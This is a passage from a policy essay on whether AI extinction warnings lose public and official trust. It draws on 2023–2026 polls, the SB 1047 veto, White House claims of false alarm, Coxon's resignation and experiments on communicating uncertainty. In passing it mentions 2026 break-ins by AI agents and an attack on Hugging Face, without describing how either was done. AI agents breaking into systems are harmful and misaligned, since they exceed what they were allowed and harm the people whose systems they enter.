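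Yudkowsky and Soares published their book after the June survey, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents came a year later, so neither can explain the rise. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, between the last two readings, but no poll shows how many of the people who became more worried had heard of it.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a later poll, apparently from September 2026. Concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, at 44 per cent compared with 45. Unless concern fell considerably among people in the middle, the national figure must have risen since 2023. After more than three years of warnings, neither liberals nor conservatives were noticeably less worried.

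Fatigue is also a poor explanation for the difference between them, because it should not depend much on how someone votes. Politics probably matters. The same warning may sound more plausible to people who distrust the government and the companies it favours than to their political opponents. If so, some of the change in these figures reflects who was in power in Washington. Someone who issues warnings and draws support increasingly from one side could also lose access to government when the other side is in power, even if his national audience is larger than ever.

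### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Their figures differ widely because their questions do.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, beginning five days after Coxon posted his thread. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The majority that the news agency Anadolu reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes all three groups, which total 63 per cent. Excluding those who saw a moderate risk, the total is 37 per cent. In the same poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

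The 17 per cent who answered "almost certainly" expressed more certainty than most of the prominent warners do. Hubinger was treated as an alarmist for putting the risk above 10 per cent within a decade. It seems more likely that many respondents used "almost certainly" loosely to say they were frightened than that a sixth of Americans are gloomier than Anthropic's own safety researchers. That is a reason not to read such answers as forecasts. The result also supports the worry that listeners turn a warner's "could" into "will", although the poll doesn't show whether these respondents got their certainty from a warner.

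YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. The most popular option was to slow it down, though most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

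At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt each other, as the CBS poll had also found.

These figures and the earlier ones do not show that fear of extinction rose from 43 per cent in June 2025 to 63 and then 73 per cent. Someone can be concerned about a potential threat without thinking it likely, and can see a moderate risk without being especially concerned. Even small changes of wording matter. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but this is a different question from the one about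 AI, so the figure can't be treated as part of that series.

These polls also can't show how much Coxon changed anyone's mind, because none of the pollsters had asked the same question just before he resigned. They do show that in September 2026, after three and a half years of extinction warnings, many Americans still told pollsters that they took the danger seriously. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had already stopped believing the warnings.

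### What people think of AI scientists and companies

People could keep believing in the danger while losing trust in those who warn of it, so surveys of trust should be more relevant than surveys of belief. The available trust surveys cover whole professions or industries. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Walter and colleagues reported that the American public rated AI scientists low on prudence. Critics of those who issue warnings might attribute this to years of alarming statements.

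The rating could just as well mean that people believed the warnings. When a scientist says his field may kill everyone and his colleagues keep working in it, listeners have good reason to think AI scientists are imprudent. The rating also covers a whole profession, including Hinton, people who think he is badly mistaken, and many thousands who have never spoken publicly about extinction. If the public thinks less of the people building AI because it trusts those warning about it, the average rating will fall even though the people giving the warnings have gained trust.

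Surveys about AI companies raise the same difficulty. Trippenbach and colleagues report that when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. People in the CBS News poll tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and 86 per cent of those in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards for these companies.

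Altman and Amodei have warned of extinction while running AI companies, so distrust of the industry probably makes some people doubt their warnings. But people have many other reasons to distrust technology companies, including their data centres, their wealth and their effect on jobs. To isolate the effect of the warnings on trust, a researcher would need to know how much people would have trusted Altman if he had sold the same products and never mentioned extinction, and a single survey can't show that. The distrust may even help warners who have left the industry, such as Coxon, because their accusations confirm what many people already suspect.

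### The missing experiment

No study has tracked how the same listeners respond when a named person warns them repeatedly and the predicted date then passes without a catastrophe. Existing experiments each cover part of this. The British game about extreme seasons included false alarms, but its forecasts did not come from a person. The Professor Wilson study measured trust in a person after one blog post. The AI experiments used real warnings but ended before anyone could learn whether the warnings were right.

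A proper test would randomly assign people to three groups and send everyone a short monthly message from the same real person, with the same biography. The first group would get warnings with dates, such as a forecast that AI agents will cause a major blackout by a certain month. The second would get equally alarming warnings without dates. The third would get messages about AI that never mention danger. Participants would rate how much they trusted the sender and how likely his next claim was to be true, before the first message and after every later one.

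The comparisons would then separate two proposed causes of lost trust, repeated alarm and failed forecasts. If trust fell faster in the second group than in the third, repeated alarm would be reducing trust even without a failed forecast. If the first group's trust then dropped below the second's when a deadline passed, the false alarm would be responsible. Continuing for a year afterwards would show whether the loss lasted, as Premise 5 requires. Researchers should also record how many people open each message, because someone who still trusts a warner may have stopped reading him.

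The forecasts would have to be about something less severe than extinction, because the experiment only works if some of them come true. The researchers should also avoid frightening people for months with invented alarms. They could work with someone who has already published many forecasts, some with dates and some without, and choose which ones each group receives. Participants would then read only forecasts that person had sincerely made.

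Such an experiment would be expensive but not impossibly large. It would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trust of a tenth of a standard deviation. Keeping most participants is feasible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that 1,241 of the 1,330 Americans who answered its questions in February and March 2026 did so again in June and July. If the experiment lost 7 per cent of its participants at each of five follow-ups, it would have to start with about 2,260 people in each group, or 6,800 across three groups.

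A cheaper version could use deadlines from existing warnings. *AI 2027* placed an intelligence explosion in mid-2027, and Coxon has said that things could be out of control by the end of that year. Researchers could ask a panel now how far it trusts Kokotajlo and Coxon, then ask again in 2028 after reminding a random half of the panel exactly what each man had said and how confident he had been. The other half would rely on memory. Any difference between the two halves' answers would show how much of any lost trust came from misremembering the forecast. The first round has to take place before the deadlines pass, because people who have watched a forecast fail do not reliably remember how much they used to believe it.

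## Standing with governments and experts, 2023 to 2026

A panel of ordinary people would reveal little about warners' access to government, because a few hundred ministers, legislators and advisers decide whether a government consults a warner and acts on their advice. These officials listen to donors, party leaders and generals as well as to voters. Their interest in extinction warnings rose sharply in 2023, fell during 2024 and 2025, and returned in 2026. The fall looks like the harm Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, but it supports his argument only if officials stopped listening because they thought the warnings had failed or because they were tired of them.

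### The welcome of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models.

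The warnings only partly explain why governments took up AI. Bostrom's book had been out for nine years before any government called a summit. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let ministers try the technology themselves and probably put AI on their agenda, but it doesn't explain why they talked about catastrophe. A government alarmed only by a chatbot would more naturally have discussed jobs, schools or false news. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a hostile article published the week after Biden's order, describes how open letters and interviews on *60 Minutes* had brought the extinction argument into the mainstream, and how Barack Obama and other leaders took up similar worries.

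Experts had not reached a consensus, however. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, described that year's manifestos and testimony as battles between factions, some worried about the far future, some alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos already in use, and some focused on revenue. An official who tired of one faction could easily turn to credentialed people in another.

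### The veto in California

The first big defeat came in California, home to most of the leading American AI companies. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and aimed to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down, and allowed the attorney general to sue those that did not comply. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent computer scientist, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and several other California Democrats in Congress. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

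Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it would miss smaller ones used in risky settings and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not claim that the warnings had proved false, and wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He may have had unstated reasons, but the most likely one, pressure from an industry very important to California's budget, has nothing to do with anyone's forecasts.

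Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He would have had little reason to sign it if he had dismissed the people warning of catastrophe as not credible.

### Paris, and a claim that the forecasts were wrong

In Washington, the November 2024 election mattered more than any forecast. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three weeks later, at an international summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, though Britain complained that it said too little about national security.

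The change of tone extended beyond the United States. France had named the meeting the AI Action Summit months before Trump's victory, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote about €109 billion of investment. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, which made it harder to argue for going slowly.

The White House did not call the warnings a false alarm until August 2025. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which Altman had promoted heavily and many users found disappointing. David Sacks, the venture capitalist in charge of Trump's AI policy, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

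This is the closest real counterpart to the scene Ó hÉigeartaigh set in 2028, and it came three years early. But by August the administration had already revoked Biden's order and changed its message in Paris, so disappointment with GPT-5 can't have caused either decision. It gave officials an argument for a policy they had already chosen. The argument was weak, because one disappointing model is some evidence against a forecast of AGI by 2027 but almost none against a forecast of AGI by 2040. Sacks may still have done the warners some harm, because undecided legislators who heard that the forecasts had failed could easily use that as an excuse to stop listening.

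For an MIT Technology Review article after these setbacks, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, his introduction to the article on his site Obsolete, reports that they were still committed to the cause. Most admitted that they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

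Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to the charge of false alarm by saying that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". His reply fits some warnings better than others, since *AI 2027* has a year in its title. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that specialists had once expected AGI to take many decades, and that most now expected it in somewhere between a few years and 20. She thought a large effort would be justified even if AGI were 30 years away.

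These 20 people had kept some of their access. They pointed to the European Union's AI Act, SB 53 and new interest among members of Congress, though they feared for all three. Hinton said that he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had gone to China and explained the danger to Shanghai's party secretary, a Politburo member, and that the secretary had understood it. Lovely's interviewees are poor judges of whether the warnings had backfired, because anyone who thought so would probably have left the field and not been on his list. But their account suggests that the loss was largely confined to the White House and its allies.

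### Did the warners provoke the backlash?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that when concern about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable and would leave the subject polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 the prospect of AI's benefits was driving many political decisions, although he believed the real danger had come much closer.

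Elsewhere in the essay Amodei gives a different explanation, which fits the record better. He says that Anthropic made the same cautious case for modest rules when the subject was popular and after it became unpopular. American policymakers largely rejected those proposals too, including limits on selling advanced chips to China, and he attributes this to the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. If policymakers rejected careful and sensational warnings alike, sensational language can't explain much of the rejection.

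Amodei names no officials who took the danger seriously until sensational language put them off. He would need such examples to argue that the sensational voices had discredited the subject for everyone. In a footnote he says that the public, unlike policymakers, seemed very concerned about AI's risks. This suggests that alarming talk had not put people off in general, though politicians may be quicker than voters to avoid a cause that sounds eccentric.

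In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur and blaming the backlash on people who had been trying to prevent a disaster. Amodei has a commercial reason to keep his distance from anyone who would shut down his company. He also gave a warning of his own in the essay Zvi was criticizing, writing that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners could be one or two years away and that humanity needs to wake up.

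A year earlier Ben Landau-Taylor, who later wrote the history of mistaken fears in Palladium, had argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the warners' trouble was that powerful people believed them, or at least half of what they said. He wrote that by insisting superintelligence was possible and would be supremely powerful, they had inspired entrepreneurs to try to build it.

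Landau-Taylor's evidence is a series of introductions and investments. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to the warners' causes, was another early investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and within months they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the warners, gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and that both thought it entirely plausible but didn't explain why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

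He expected the same thing to happen with governments. If the warners persuaded Washington that AI was too important to leave to private companies, the government would develop it for military purposes, as it had done with other powerful technologies over the past century. He did not think a delay would help either, because he believed American institutions were becoming less competent every year. He added that the warners had not agreed on a programme that a sympathetic official could adopt. Some wanted safety tests for new models, which others thought gave false comfort, and they disagreed about whether to keep the West ahead of China or seek a treaty with it.

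Landau-Taylor shows that people worried about AI were present when the leading laboratories began, but not that the laboratories wouldn't have existed without them. Rapid progress in machine learning after 2012 was attracting money from companies that weren't concerned about extinction, and someone else might have founded a rival to DeepMind a year or two later. Still, if he is even partly right, the number of officials who listen to a warning is a bad measure of its success, because an official can accept what it says about AI's power and ignore what it says about the danger.

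In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the person who posted the essay disagreed strongly with many parts of it but could not easily recall a better one by an outsider. The most effective reply was that most people who want to buy time want it for research on controlling AI, and that technical knowledge accumulates even while governments decay. Others doubted that there was enough progress for this to work, and one thought the problem might remain unsolved after a hundred years of effort. Another participant said that most policy organisations were not seeking a pause but wanted things like transparency and groundwork for international agreements. Someone else admitted that the military argument was old, and that fear of it had kept many of them away from government until two or three years earlier.

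A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* blamed the movement's leaders for some of the damage, citing the "terribly executed attempt to oust Altman" in November 2023. OpenAI's board had dismissed him and had to take him back within days. But the reply defended slower development, arguing that a dangerous technology would probably cause smaller accidents first and that a slower pace would give society longer to learn from them. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were accidents of roughly that kind.

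### What brought attention back

By April 2026 the warners had still won little action in Washington. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the Capitol with two researchers based in North America and, by video link, two from China. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), he told them the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat, three years after the one-sentence statement. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said governments had done little in response to three years of warnings. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, attributed the weakness of international efforts to uncertainty about the risks and to tension between the two countries, both of which could hinder those efforts even if no one had stopped believing the warners.

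The first sign of change came from the White House, before the break-ins. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes an executive order of 2 June under which the government assesses new models and requires 30 days of security analysis before the most powerful ones go on general release. By that account, the order was a response to national security concerns, and the administration still didn't seem to see AI as inherently dangerous. In July John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Reuters that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks".

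Coxon resigned on 8 September. The next day Ted Cruz, the conservative Texan who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was asked about him on the television programme *The View*. In 2025 Cruz had led an attempt to stop states regulating AI. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Cruz had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. It reminded him that Musk, a guest on his podcast the year before, had put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Cruz cited Musk's warning as a reason for concern, whereas under the cry-wolf effect it should have made him readier to dismiss Coxon's.

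Other members of Congress responded just as quickly. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker to call a special session on AI, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Five months earlier, Sanders had complained that senators were not discussing the subject at all.

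Coxon prompted these statements, but he had less influence on the proposals behind them. Thune and Klobuchar were already drafting their bill. Greg Casar, a Texan Democrat, had joined Sanders the week before in proposing a ban on superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill he already supported that would require a way to shut AI down. The break-ins in July had also given legislators a concrete event to worry about.

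The attention did not immediately lead to new laws. In Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that the country's only protections were still voluntary and that no agency could investigate a serious AI incident.

Two days after Coxon's thread, Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". That month his government urged the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, to leave AI largely unregulated. On 29 September he met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House. According to the Associated Press, six companies signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei and Altman have both warned of extinction, but their invitations are weak evidence that the warnings brought them access,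 because a president has reason to consult the heads of such large companies whether or not they have issued warnings.

Trump thinks AI is enormously important and wants his country to have it first, which resembles the position Landau-Taylor predicted. But he need not have learned this from the people issuing warnings, since Chinese progress and the companies' own promises would have been enough to convince him.

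### The charge of self-interest

An official who does not want to act on a warning can question the warner instead. Critics most often say that the warning serves the warner's interests, as in the accusation of criti-hype. In 2023, Techdirt called Altman's talk of "lights out for all of us" panic marketing. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, revived the charge in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He reasons that companies worth so much must appear to own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology able to end civilisation. He thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or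 not Coxon or Amodei intends them to.

Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI products, and his findings fit poorly with this argument. The themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency, and the commercials show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. When companies pay for and control the message, they seem to sell convenience. He could reply that investors and television viewers want different things. But then one would expect companies to welcome the warnings, even though a warning that leads to a pause, a ban or 30 days of government testing costs investors money.

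A related accusation is that large companies spread fear to obtain rules that small rivals cannot afford. In CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said people who issue warnings might be unintentionally helping big technology companies in this way. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought some companies were creating the fear deliberately to avoid competing with freely available models. Jones suspects the same of Anthropic's support for state laws. Amodei replies in his essay that SB 53 and a similar New York law, both of which Anthropic supported, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule that burdens only large companies is unlikely to keep small ones out, though a future law could be drafted differently.

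The charge has force against executives, but critics usually conclude too much from it. If a chief executive would issue the same warning whether or not he believed it, his warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and the listener should set it aside and look for a witness with less to gain. Hinton had left Google before he began to speak freely, and Yudkowsky has no AI model to sell. Jones distrusts the companies and dismisses the apocalyptic predictions as hype, but he believes part of what they say, writing that an AI that builds biological weapons or attacks essential infrastructure would be a serious risk.

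### Guilt by association

A second way to discredit warners is to treat them as agents of a movement or a party. Many organisations that lobby on extinction risk have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Landau-Taylor writes that the movement's reputation suffered in 2022, when police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, its second-largest donor, over a huge financial fraud. He also traces the money behind its influence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million for work on AI governance to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. RAND's president was a longtime effective altruist. In 2024 Open Philanthropy directed about $15 million to small policy organisations. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) attacked the warners from the left, calling them some of the industry's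 biggest champions.

These links matter only for judging how many people have reached the conclusion independently. An official who counts endorsements from ten organisations that depend on one donor as ten separate judgements will overestimate that number. A donor's crimes are not evidence of how a machine will behave. Landau-Taylor's own account also makes a disciplined conspiracy unlikely, since he complains that the warners cannot agree on a policy or even on what to call themselves.

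Association with a party is probably more damaging, because elections change who is in charge. The warners helped to shape Biden's policy, so his successor had a partisan reason to discard it. They can respond by finding allies in both parties, and there is some evidence that positions don't always follow party lines. Pelosi opposed SB 1047 although a Democrat wrote it, and in September 2026 Cruz and Luna sounded much like Sanders. This agreement may not last, because polls show liberals becoming more worried than conservatives.

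### Rank and motive

Critics can also attack the individual, as some did when they smeared Coxon over his career. He was 27, and International Business Times reported that he stayed at OpenAI until July 2026, so he spent at most about ten weeks at Anthropic before he resigned. That is a fair reason to doubt how well he knew the company. But he had relevant experience, having done three years of research on training large models and been a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best-known models.

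More senior colleagues gave the best answer to the attack on his rank. Hubinger had endorsed his account, and Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, added that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. If that is right, a more senior witness would have been at least as alarming. But both men work on safety, which is more likely to attract people who already fear AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what engineers in other departments believe. An anonymous survey of employees, broken down by seniority and department, could test Marks's claim.

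Rank also matters more for some of Coxon's statements than for others. He needed only to talk to his colleagues to report that they fear extinction, and a junior employee can do that as well as a director. His forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 needs evidence that other people can examine. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen and no evidence for it. Unlike the smears, that objection would apply equally to a Nobel laureate who said the same thing.

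## Blunt or hedged: how the wording changes the cost

People who issue warnings can change their wording more quickly than their professional standing. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that as a scientist he owed people the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. But as a citizen who wanted them to act, he needed news coverage, which called for simple, frightening statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to decide on a balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." Critics who accused him of recommending exaggeration often left out that last sentence.

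People who warn about AI disagree about how blunt to be. Some think stating their alarm plainly is both the honest and the effective choice, while others think it uses up credibility they will need later.

### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues for bluntness. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who fear AI to say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. By courage he means naming the problem that worries you, without being rude or claiming more certainty than you have. He approves of saying "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", but objects when someone who fears superintelligence tells an official only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons.

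Soares thinks that raising a milder concern in place of the real one also damages credibility. Listeners notice evasion, he argues, and a person who believes everyone may die but asks only for annual safety reports seems to be hiding something. An official who has heard only about biological weapons may also lose patience when the same visitor returns a year later to say that humanity is about to end. Soares recalls a dinner in late 2024 where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them told an elected official was that AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start within three years.

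His main evidence is the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through slight personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also mostly responded well.

Soares admits that this evidence is partly filtered. Few of the famous strangers he emailed replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and he lost track of all the attempts. Even if the seven security professionals had been a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent. Several members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public, presumably because they still expected being associated with it to harm them. The endorsements show that a blunt message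 need not repel serious people, but they can't show that a more cautious book would have done worse.

His other example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded from the veto that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from remarks by Cruz and Vance, who talked about competition with China and rules that protect large companies. He thought they had mistaken a bill about survival for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He concedes that the veto fits both theories.

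In the discussion below the essay, a critic asked who would have switched to support a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That is a much weaker claim than that courage wins votes. The critic also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, though ChatGPT had already impressed many people by then.

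A former organiser at the campaign group PauseAI had expected people who joined over other complaints about AI to become concerned about extinction later. He persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but nobody joined. He now wants every campaign to lead with extinction. In the Centre for Future Generations test by Trippenbach and colleagues, however, extinction was the least motivating of six themes. They tested a general sample, while he was looking for committed volunteers, who may respond to different things.

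### The case for caution

In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised saying openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade. The writer who later searched for refuted predictions of catastrophe similarly advised people who name dates to emphasise their uncertainty, and people who propose rules to present them as protection against a possible disaster, not a certain one. The writer also suggested, less confidently, spending less effort on forecasting when dangerous AI will come and more on plans that would work if it came soon. A government can prepare for dangerous AI to arrive in 2027 without anyone predicting that it will.

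A commenter replied that this approach would satisfy technical experts but move nobody to act. He argued that politicians rarely respond urgently to a speaker who qualifies every sentence, and that only specialists punish overconfidence. He added that many people will accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction to get AI's benefits. He stated his own estimate, about 90 per cent, and accepted that he would look foolish if humanity survived.

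He is probably right about what attracts attention, since climate forecasts that left out uncertainty appeared in more search results. His claim that only specialists care about accuracy is doubtful, because ordinary residents in Ripberger's tornado survey trusted the Weather Service less when they thought its warnings were inaccurate. It is also unclear whether experts respond much to wording. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read one of four passages, including a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. They rated Russell's passage most favourably, but none of the four clearly changed their opinions.

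A hedged warning can also be more accurate. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay thought that, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster, there were many possible futures in which a badly designed halt would make things worse, so he could not honestly call for a halt without saying what kind. He compared the call for a halt to the Iranian left's demand for an end to the Shah's rule, which was reasonable in itself but left open what would follow.

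The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a warning can be blunt about how bad the outcome would be without saying that it is certain to happen or giving a date. The statement "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills everyone, and no company should be allowed to take it" meets Soares's standard of courage and also states the uncertainty, as Ó hÉigeartaigh asked.

### What a number does to trust

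Several experiments have tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a speaker. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read that a report had estimated British unemployment at 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

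| What readers saw | Trust in the figure (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the figure or in the writers, while the vague statement reduced both. Across all four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the figure, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for the vague statement, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The researchers then tested a range in an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers, and found no loss of trust. A later pair of studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), also found that vague wording damaged trust in the information more than a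 range did, though the vague wording lowered trust in the source in only one of the two.

These experiments concerned measured facts. Extinction warnings are forecasts, so a study of sea-level predictions is a closer comparison. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, gave a national sample of Americans a prediction of how far the sea would rise. Adding both a best and a worst case to the most likely figure increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. Some participants then read a further sentence saying that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways" (Stanford News, 2019). That sentence cancelled the benefit and left the share of people with high trust in scientists 4.9 percentage points lower than among those who had seen only the most likely figure.

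People who warn about AI often describe the worst case and then add that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. Both resemble the versions that failed to help. A warner who said "my best guess is 10 per cent, and I could defend anything from 2 to 30" would be closer to the version that worked. The comparison is loose, because the sea can rise by anything from one foot to seven, while humanity either survives or doesn't. Listeners may also ask how the warner arrived at the 2 and the 30, as Ball did about Hubinger's 10.

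Concrete events may matter more than any statement of probability. In August 2026 the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested scripts about catastrophic AI risk on American audiences. The first script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second used a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face instead and had a sizable persuasive effect. Engagious had rewritten the scripts between the two rounds, so the attack may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result suggests one way out of Schneider's bind, which is to describe something that has already happened, since that can alarm people without exaggeration.

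### Asking for a policy

Many scientists fear losing credibility if they say what governments should do as well as describe a danger. John Kotcher, who led an experiment on the question at George Mason University, told Eos that the culture of science strongly pressures researchers to avoid anything resembling advocacy. His team showed a national sample of Americans Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for particular policies. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six statements did not harm his credibility or his colleagues', and the exception was a call to build more nuclear power stations.

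People therefore seem to object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in the publisher's press release (2017), welcomed the findings but said nobody should take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking of the consequences. The experiment also tested single posts, so the results might differ for someone who demands a ban on superintelligence every week.

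Cautious warners also worry that extreme allies will discredit them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's demands and its methods separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

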